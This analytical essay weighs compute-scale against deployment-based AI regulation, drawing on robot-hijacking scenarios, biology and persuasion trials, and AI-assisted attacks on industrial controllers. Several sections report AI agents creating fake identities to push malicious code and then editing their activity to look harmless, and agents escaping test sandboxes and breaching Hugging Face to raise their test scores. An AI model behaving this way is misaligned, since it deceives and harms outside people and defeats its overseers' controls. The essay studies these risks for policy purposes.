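*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), starts from the point that a robot with many uses for its owner also has many uses for anyone who hacks it. The paper counts cars, drones, and household and business robots together, and warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. The warning depends on artificial general intelligence, which doesn't yet exist by the paper's definition, and on robots that move well, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run such an AI.

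The paper's most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while self-driving vehicles block the roads so that emergency services can't get through, and driverless trains block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. The paper gives no probability for this scenario, and somebody would still have to obtain a large quantity of explosives.

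The proposed precautions mostly limit the machine:

- Manufacturers would restrict a robot's speed, range of motion and torque (turning force) to what its job requires.
- Robots would accept software updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station, so an attacker couldn't change them remotely in the middle of a task.
- Robots would ignore wireless signals, apart from an encrypted channel for authorised human controllers and a few safety signals.
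- General intelligence would stay out of robot controllers, which would use narrower software for navigation and similar tasks.

Vermeer and colleagues prefer specialised robots because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They accept that this has a drawback, since the abilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful, and they doubt that any comprehensive restriction would avoid economic harm.

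The encrypted channel would let people stop a malfunctioning robot. But if every robot of one make used the same channel, an attacker who obtained the keys could command all of them.

### When a whole fleet fails together

Engineers call this problem **correlated failure**, meaning that machines fail together because they share a cause. For example, two fleets could each have a million machines, with each machine failing on average once in a million hours. In the first fleet, the machines fail independently. In the second, they fail only through a shared fault, which stops or misdirects all of them in the same hour, on average once in a million hours.

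| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per hour | 1 | 1 |
| Failures in an ordinary hour | Usually none, one or two | None |
| Ten or more failures in the same hour | About once in 1,000 years | About once in 114 years |
| Failures in the worst case | Very rarely more than ten in an hour | 1,000,000 in an hour |

Suppose each failure has a 1% chance of killing someone. Both fleets then average about 88 deaths a year, so they look equally safe by that measure. But in the first, someone dies about every four days, and hospitals and investigators can deal with each accident. In the second, no one dies for about a century, and then 10,000 people die in an hour.

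A good safety record is also much weaker evidence against a fault shared by all the machines than against independent failures. In one hour, a million machines gather a million hours of experience with independent failures, but only one hour of experience with an event that hits all of them at once. Waymo's 270 million miles therefore provide very little evidence about whether somebody could send a harmful command to the whole fleet, even though they provide a lot about ordinary crashes.

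Waymo has already had mild versions of the problem. Its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop signs were out. The company updated the software across its whole fleet by November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the number of cars under scrutiny at nearly 2,900. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a separate Waymo recall in June 2026, after several robotaxis had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

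A mistake in Waymo's software, such as ignoring a school bus, can be present in every car that runs it, whereas a human driver's bad habit is limited to that driver. Shared software is also quicker to repair, because one update can reach thousands of cars, which is impossible with human drivers. The Waymo cars shared a flaw, as the 737 MAX planes did, but it didn't cause them all to fail at once. Each car went wrong only when it met a bus or a closed ramp. A whole fleet would fail in the same hour only if something set off the flaw everywhere at once, such as a faulty update, the loss of a service that every machine depends on, or an attacker's command.

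This gives the scale view an argument that doesn't depend on dangerous skills. Very large models are expensive to train, so only a few companies make them, and they are general enough to run many kinds of machine. If carmakers, warehouse owners and hospitals all built their robots on the same model, one hidden flaw could affect seemingly unrelated products. A regulator who inspected each product separately might never notice the connection. But this risk depends on how widely people use a model, and training compute is only a rough guide to that, since a small model that everyone installs poses the same problem.

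Even a small program can kill if it controls a machine with enough energy, as MCAS did. How many people it can kill depends on how far each machine's effects reach and how many machines can fail together. A small program that sets the chlorine dose at one waterworks endangers one town. If 500 waterworks install it and take updates from the same server, one bad update could endanger 500 towns in a night, with no change in the program's size or training compute.

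## Can a model cause mass harm through people, money and data alone?

The strong deployment view implies that a model that controls no machinery is harmless. This could be wrong because people could do the physical work for the model, or because the harm could be a loss of money or data, which needs no physical work. Two large experiments and three security incidents, all published in 2026, bear on one or both possibilities.

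### People as a model's hands

A model can inform someone who already wants to cause harm, persuade someone who doesn't, or deceive someone about what they are doing, such as an engineer who opens a valve because of a false alarm. If it has access to money, it can also pay people. Most dangerous equipment already has people around it who know how to use it and are allowed to, so a model that can influence them doesn't need its own connection to the equipment.

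Supporters of the deployment view answer that the need for practical skill and controlled materials is still an obstacle, as it was with the drug-discovery system's poisons, and that anyone the model recruits may report the plan.

These obstacles are much greater for some routes than for others. A beginner who gets advice from a model still has to master the practical work and find the materials. The engineer at the waterworks already has the skill, the chemicals and the keys, so the only remaining obstacle is that the engineer might detect the lie. We therefore can't conclude that deception would fail from evidence that advice does little for beginners.

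### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners learn laboratory skills that could be misused. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

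The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. Its five tasks imitated making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had made them.

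| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew the cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew the cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The two groups differed by one person on the main measure. Growing cells was the only task where the models clearly seem to have helped. Participants with models succeeded at it about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session.

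Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that a beginner with a language model is about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task as a beginner without one. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true figure with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have made people anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely. People with models also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models than without them reached the stage.

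The headline result is weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues designed the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a worrying effect. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, because the trial would almost certainly have shown it if the models of mid-2025 had made beginners five times as successful at a typical task.

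The study is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had the most trouble with the models' help on assembling DNA, because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Better models may have fixed this, since it is largely a matter of knowledge and calculation. Other difficulties may have lasted longer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, participants who had the models also became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

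The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately. But they were also beginners working alone, which made it harder, since a trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result also doesn't cover newly designed pathogens, such as those in RAND's extinction study, or small models built for biological design.

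AI developers describe the danger as more serious. According to Hong and colleagues, the leading companies name biological misuse as one of the most important emerging risks to study, and the best models now outperform experts in written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. The trial is a good reason not to treat such scores as a measure of what a beginner can do in a laboratory. A high score reported in 2026 shows that the model has the knowledge, but researchers would have to repeat the trial with that model to find out how much a beginner can do with it.

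### Models against expert persuaders

Persuasion doesn't require the model to teach anyone a practical skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically of about 14 minutes, with a person or a model that was trying to change their mind, and gave a second rating. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The models moved opinion about 13 points further than these neutral chats did, a larger effect than any group of human persuaders achieved.

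| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, helped to choose the topics, and could win up to £1,000. Many of them returned for the second experiment after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but the models still led by about 4 points.

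The models' main advantage was the amount of information they could supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the models were limited to short messages at human speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasiveness rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were false.

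In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

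The experiments provide little evidence about whether a model could talk an unwilling person into a serious crime. Giving 21 pence to a children's charity is a much smaller step than helping to poison a reservoir. The researchers also paid volunteers to sit through the conversation, whereas most people would ignore a stranger who sent them 300 words at a time. The experiments are more informative about fraud. Influence that fades within months is a weakness in a political campaign, but a fraudster only needs the victim to believe the story until they open a file or send a payment.

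Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a shortage of human labour used to limit scams and campaigns of personal pressure, and that persuasive AI helps remove this limit. Suppose one employee in 200 would fall for a trick. A fraudster with time to approach five people has about a 2.5% chance of finding such an employee, while an AI system that approaches 500 has about a 92% chance. But almost all of those 500 people will refuse, and any of them can warn the others. Approaching more people raises the chance of being caught as well as the chance of success, so the outcome depends on how quickly the targets share warnings.

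### Fake identities in a British test

In July 2026, during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) tried to deceive real people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test covered seven models and used simulated network attacks. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions.

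In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only on an isolated system. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but judged that the agents had come close to succeeding in several cases.

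Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models. The choice of model clearly mattered, since all the agents had similar access. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and much of the count comes from this one continuous line of activity.

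The institute had also made the behaviour more likely, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not complete the task without going beyond its limits. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people rather than part of the exercise, but the people they contacted would have suffered the same harm either way.

This incident is harder to explain under the deployment view than the persuasion experiments are. The agent controlled no machinery and sought approval from one person, the maintainer. If the maintainer had approved the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the next version of the software, including people who had never used an AI model.

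### The break-in at Hugging Face

A larger incident earlier the same month did cause damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills under reduced safeguards. The test computers should have kept the models off the internet and apart from one another, but they got past these controls and spent several days inside the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

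Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

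The agents broke in to look for a way to score better on their test, which required no intention to harm anyone. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents already had an answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would require further proof, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

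The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and similar keys). The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. When it published the disclosure on July 16, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It had to rebuild the affected computers, replace the credentials and advise its users to replace theirs. OpenAI later added that some of its agents had copied private test data into a public dataset.

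An attacker who changed those public packages could have done far more harm, because other companies download them and build them into their own products. The agents were trying to get answers to a test, so they had no reason to do this, but someone with worse intentions and an equally capable model would.

The investigation also showed that placing safeguards in the model can hinder defenders. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers. The agents, however, were running under reduced safeguards and kept going.

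### The theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than four times the previous record, the $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers took from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The FBI attributed the Binance theft to North Korea too, but North Korea denies responsibility.

The thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance by gaining access to the service that approves its transactions, so they didn't have to move anything physical. In hundred-dollar notes, that sum would weigh about 63 tonnes and take several lorries to carry. According to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, they moved about 233 million units of one digital coin, XRP, out of five online wallets in four minutes. They also took bitcoin and other coins. They had set up a way to keep moving money after Binance halted withdrawals, and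 the exchange took about four hours to shut it down.

Binance says that about $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted. It used its own money to replace 98% of the missing assets within two days, but the thieves still had much of what they took. The journalists Yaffe-Bellany and Volz cite an estimate by the analytics firm TRM Labs that $2.4 billion had moved to where the companies that issue digital coins could no longer freeze it. Customers apparently lost nothing, and the sources report no deaths. The case shows that a huge financial loss can happen without physical machinery, but not that such a loss amounts to a catastrophe.

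AI's part in the theft is easy to exaggerate. In the first days, The National reported that there was no evidence of AI in the attack. Analysts noticed thousands of rapid transfers afterwards, which suggested automated money laundering, but ordinary software can do that. Then, on November 3, Binance published a preliminary report, which The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises as a campaign that took months:

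- In June, an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
- In September, they used a fake job interview to get another engineer to download a programming exercise that contained malicious software.
- On October 20, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers, where they found the permission they needed.
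- On October 29, they used stolen credentials to reach the wallet systems.

The attackers misused an AI tool at one stage of the theft, but Binance has not said which of its functions they misused, according to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026). Binance also hasn't concluded that AI carried out the transfers, as dientuungdung.vn's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* points out, and independent experts have yet to confirm its findings. None of these accounts names the model inside the tool. The theft is therefore not evidence that a frontier model did the harm, or even that the attackers needed AI. The Bybit thieves had tricked the chief executive into approving a transaction that looked routine, with no reported help from AI.

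Binance's account fits the deployment view better than the scale view. The attackers used the internal tool to get from one engineer's computer to others, and the company has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. A regulator could not have learned about that route from the amount of computation that went into the tool's model. But the route led to a signing service rather than a machine, so a version of the deployment view limited to machinery would not have covered it either.

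Binance says it stopped 57 other attacks with suspected links to North Korea in 2026, many of which used fake interviews or malicious developer tools. If that count is complete, its detection stopped 57 of 58 attacks, but the one that got through still cost $6.3 billion.

### Should finance and software supply count as critical?

Payment networks already count as critical systems, but cryptocurrency exchanges are harder to classify. Binance has at times processed as much as two-thirds of all digital-currency transactions, yet few people use it for everyday purchases, and it reopened withdrawals within days. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz note that exchanges don't face the same regulation as banks. A sensible test would be how an institution's failure affects other people. Large banks, payment networks and the firms that settle trades between them would easily qualify as critical. An exchange would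 qualify only if its collapse could spread to those institutions, or if it would ruin a large number of people who kept their savings there.

The case for including software supply is stronger. A code library or an update server may not control anything dangerous, but the software it supplies runs in hospitals, banks and power companies. An operator could obey every rule about its own equipment and still install a harmful update from a supplier it trusts. An agent in the British test tried to insert this kind of harmful code, and Hugging Face had to check its published packages for it.

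If widely used software counted as a critical system, the deployment view would lose one of its main practical advantages, which is that regulators need only a short list of critical places. Thousands of software components are widely used, and unpaid volunteers maintain many of them. A law can't reasonably treat a volunteer like the operator of a chemical plant. It could put legal duties on the large platforms that distribute the code and on the companies that build it into critical products, which would keep the list manageable but leave gaps.

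A list of critical systems can't include every person's inbox, so a model that is good at deceiving people will always have targets outside the regulated systems. So far, there is little evidence that such deception leads to mass physical harm. Advice from models helped beginners only slightly in the laboratory, the persuasion experiments changed opinions and shifted very small sums of money, and the agent with the fake identities failed. Supporters of the deployment view have more reason to add finance and software to their list than to abandon it.

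A longer list would not have covered the July incidents. No operator had connected the models to a critical system, which was also true of Anthropic's internal incidents involving Mythos. OpenAI and the British institute were running tests, and the agents reached outside organisations from those tests. If supporters of the deployment view count internal use as deployment, they also have to count any test with a possible route to the internet. Regulators would then need to know which models are capable enough for such a route to matter.

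## Can a model take control of machinery that nobody gave it?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached computers that nobody had connected them to, but those computers ran a website. A waterworks or a power station has more obstacles between an intruder and the machinery. Supporters of the deployment view can treat a model's connections as separate from its capability only if capable models can't get past those obstacles.

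Industrial companies usually keep their **operational technology**, the computers and controllers that run equipment, on a separate network from their office computers. The controllers are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors on and off. Staff watch and command them from a control room, through supervisory software. An intruder who wants to cause damage from the internet has to:

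1. get into the office network, or find a controller that somebody has left exposed to the internet;
2. cross from the office network into the industrial one;
3. send commands that the controllers accept;
4. know which commands would do damage, and get past any safety devices that would prevent it.

### The British simulations

AISI has built two simulated networks to measure how much of such an attack a model can carry out by itself. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and the attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial site. The attack on it takes only 7 steps, but they involve office systems as well as the control system.

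The institute's paper on both networks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent of these were the first to complete any steps on Cooling Tower reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than 3. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate attack, but it did not finish the industrial one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished both.

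| | Corporate network (32 steps) | Industrial network (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Models released up to February 2026 | Not finished; best run 22 steps | Not finished; best run 3 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

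Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but even one completed attack shows that the attack was within the model's reach.

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the office systems before reaching the industrial controls. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage. AISI therefore warned in April that the failure did not necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial equipment. The May results support that warning, because three attempts got through the office systems and then the industrial steps.

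The main obstacle in this simulation was ordinary hacking, the part of the task where models have been improving fastest. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did better than the trend.

A modest improvement at each step can also greatly increase a model's chance of completing an attack with several steps. If all seven steps were equally hard and a model completed each one 60% of the time, it would finish the attack in about 3% of its attempts (0.6^7). At 84% per step, it would finish in about 30%. The real steps were not equally hard, but the arithmetic helps explain how a newer version of one model could succeed where the earlier version had failed.

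A compute threshold would almost certainly have covered both versions of Mythos Preview, so it would have worked as a filter. But a regulator could not have learned from it that only one version could finish the industrial attack. AISI points out that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model.

Models also completed more steps in the simulations when they were allowed more computation at the time of use. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million increased the number of steps by up to 59%, with no special skill needed from the person running the model. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in the corporate simulation with 10 million tokens, and AISI later reported an average of 16 with up to 100 million. The institute saw no plateau within that range and expects larger budgets to help further.

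Both simulations are easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, so it skips the first break-in. The networks are small, nobody is defending them, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The comparison with people is also rough, since AISI's estimate of the time a human expert would need for the corporate attack is 14 hours in one publication and 20 in another.

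### Real controllers in a laboratory

Real equipment might resist commands that a simulated controller would accept. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company with a large cybersecurity business, tested AI models against real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia and published the results on October 6, 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an imitation factory with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm, on a network divided into zones. The company told the models where the network's boundaries were but gave them no engineering documents or program code.

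The models achieved all eight objectives the company had set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. According to the Greek news site Infocom, the model had first mapped the arm's protective zones and limits of movement, and the movement was controlled. The test therefore showed that a model could command the arm, but not that it could make the arm do anything dangerous.

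A person had to approve every intrusion and every physical action in the study, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would take control of machinery on its own initiative. The approval requirement matters much less for misuse, because an attacker would give the approval.

The laboratory's firewalls, network zones and security software slowed or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. In other cases the models found another method or route. A setting that blocks remote starts is the kind of safeguard that supporters of the deployment view recommend, because it works the same way against a large model, a small one or a person.

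The study also found that one intrusion could cause many failures, because a single piece of supervisory software already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every controller the models had identified. Whoever took over that software could command all 14. A model also reported that it could falsify what the operators saw on their screens, which would delay any human response. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Factory Is Still Running* rightly points out that the model inferred this possibility and that there was no real operator to deceive.

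Booz Allen has an interest in alarming results because it sells protection against AI attackers. It chose the objectives and the equipment. It has not named the two models it tested, and it calls its findings preliminary. The study tested only leading models, so it can't show whether a smaller one would have failed.

An experiment by Forescout, another security company, went much less smoothly. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an attack on one industrial controller to another from the same manufacturer. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that they succeeded after eight and a half hours and about $536 of computation. But they had to steer the model away from dead ends, supply missing analysis and switch to a version that could take in more material at once. Forescout concluded that "substantial barriers remain". TechRadar's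 *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* calls the method impractical for ordinary criminals but still worrying in the hands of governments.

In Booz Allen's experiment, the models mostly used default passwords and commands that the equipment was designed to accept. Forescout's researchers had the harder task of exploiting a flaw deep in the controller's software, and Claude still needed an expert's help with it. An operator who changes the default passwords and restricts who may send commands would push an attacker towards that harder task.

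### Planning an attack and carrying it out

The security company Frenos tested planning alone, on a larger scale. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, it ran 16,980 tests on 10 models, using information about industrial systems such as water treatment plants and electricity networks. The tests included 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs.

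| Models | Success rate in developing attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 89.5% to 92.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the United States | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos acknowledges that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A plan that depends on a password the attacker lacks can look complete but fail immediately. The company also says its study does not show that AI can choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

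The study can't establish that model size caused the gap between 90% and 36%, though supporters of the scale view might read it that way. Frenos has not named the models or published their sizes, and open-weight models can be large, as Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama shows. The best foreign open-weight model scored seven times as high as the best American one, and nothing published suggests that size explains that difference. Training data, tools and release dates could all contribute. Refusals could too, since a model that is able to write a plan but declines to do so still leaves the attacker without one.

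Tools alone can make a large difference to how far a model gets in an attack. In September 2026, Booz Allen published a ranking of 18 American and Chinese models by how far each could get through an attack on a live corporate network without help. Only Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the 15th-ranked model matched Mythos after the company gave it an attack harness, software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. Booz Allen now argues that individual models are no longer the right unit for assessing risk, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*.

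This result is awkward for both views. A harness takes no training compute, so a compute threshold wouldn't cover it. It also isn't a connection to a critical system, so a rule on such connections wouldn't cover it either. But a model that ranks 15th among 18 of the world's most advanced is still capable, so the result doesn't show that a harness could do the same for a model small enough to run on a phone.

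### The Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered many of the attacker's files. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 of them, most of which were malicious programs written by AI.

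Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says Claude did most of the technical work in the intrusion. Claude planned the work and wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line program that it kept revising as parts of the attack failed. OpenAI's models processed the stolen data. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*) that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 for analysis and summaries, and that the company had banned the accounts.

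The attacker did not initially plan to target industrial equipment. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server linking it to the industrial systems. Nobody had given Claude any background on such systems, but it identified the server as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and looked for a way in. It then tried a long list of passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

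This failed attack is some of the best evidence that capability can lead to physical control. The utility had not connected Claude to anything, and the attacker apparently knew little about industrial systems. The intrusion turned towards the water supply because Claude recognised the significance of the server it had found. A less knowledgeable model might have ignored the server and kept collecting data.

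The case also supports the deployment view, because ordinary good passwords were enough to stop the attack. Dragos adds that the models used well-known hacking techniques and contributed nothing new against industrial equipment. They mainly saved time, by writing tools in hours that would normally take days or weeks. In its investigations up to the spring of 2026, Dragos had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own.

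### The American warning

On August 19, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA jointly warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unidentified attackers were using AI to write programs that could read and change the memory of Siemens industrial controllers. The attackers disguised the programs as monitoring tools, and their main targets included water, energy, chemical and food companies. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such programs.

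They believed the attackers were studying the equipment and preparing to disrupt it later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The warning is therefore evidence that attackers find AI useful against industrial controllers, but not that AI has yet helped them damage a plant.

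The agencies did not say which AI models the attackers had used. The programs relied on public information, known flaws and freely available software, so the attackers may not have needed a frontier model. The recommended precautions were all for operators: installing updates, taking controllers off the internet, strengthening passwords and watching for unusual commands.

People can already do physical damage this way. In the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and a loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that a July attack on 30 community water systems in Minnesota showed signs of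 Iranian involvement.

How much a model's capability matters therefore depends on how well the plant is secured. If a waterworks leaves its controllers open to the internet, a person with modest skills can reach them, and so perhaps can someone using a small model. A rule that covers only the largest models does little to protect that waterworks. If the operator has closed the easy routes, only a very capable attacker will get through, and the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could decide whether an attack succeeds.

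A deployment rule that applies only when an operator installs AI would not cover these cases. The Mexican utility had not put an AI system in charge of its pumps, yet an AI system tried to reach them. A duty to protect controllers would have to apply to every operator of critical equipment, including those that use no AI.

### Is engineering knowledge still scarce?

Attackers get into industrial systems far more often than they wreck them. The industrial security team at Kaspersky, a Russian company, reviewed about forty incidents from the second quarter of 2026 and described many modern attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* quotes that review and argues that few attackers have had the necessary engineering knowledge. Sending a command to a controller is fairly easy, but to destroy a machine, an attacker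 has to know which settings will break it.

Three of the article's cases show how widely attackers differ in this knowledge:

- At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in the refrigeration system in a way that destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.
- ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, deleted itself because of a programming error. Its developers had also never finished the part that was supposed to change the water treatment.
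- Fast16, a sabotage program with parts that date from 2005, quietly corrupted the results of engineering simulations, including some used in nuclear weapons research. Its developers understood the physics well enough to choose which calculations to spoil.

Software can also have a physical effect through people. Fast16 never controlled any machinery, but it could have led engineers to build something faulty.

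This scarcity offers little protection if someone lacks only general engineering knowledge and has access to a good model. Large models learn a great deal of general engineering from textbooks and manuals. Claude recognised the industrial server in Mexico without help. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model found a protective relay, a device that cuts the power after an electrical fault, and identified it as important for safety. Current models can also help programmers fix errors and finish incomplete code like that in ZionSiphon.

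Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get. An attacker needs to know which valve feeds which tank, what the staff would notice and which limits are mechanical. A model can't learn most of this in training and has to work it out from the plant's files, screens and network traffic. Human attackers can do this. The same article describes an Iran-affiliated group that copied project files from American controllers and falsified the readings on operators' displays. Booz Allen's models also learned enough about an unfamiliar laboratory to move a robotic arm, but they didn't have to work out how to ruin a chemical process.

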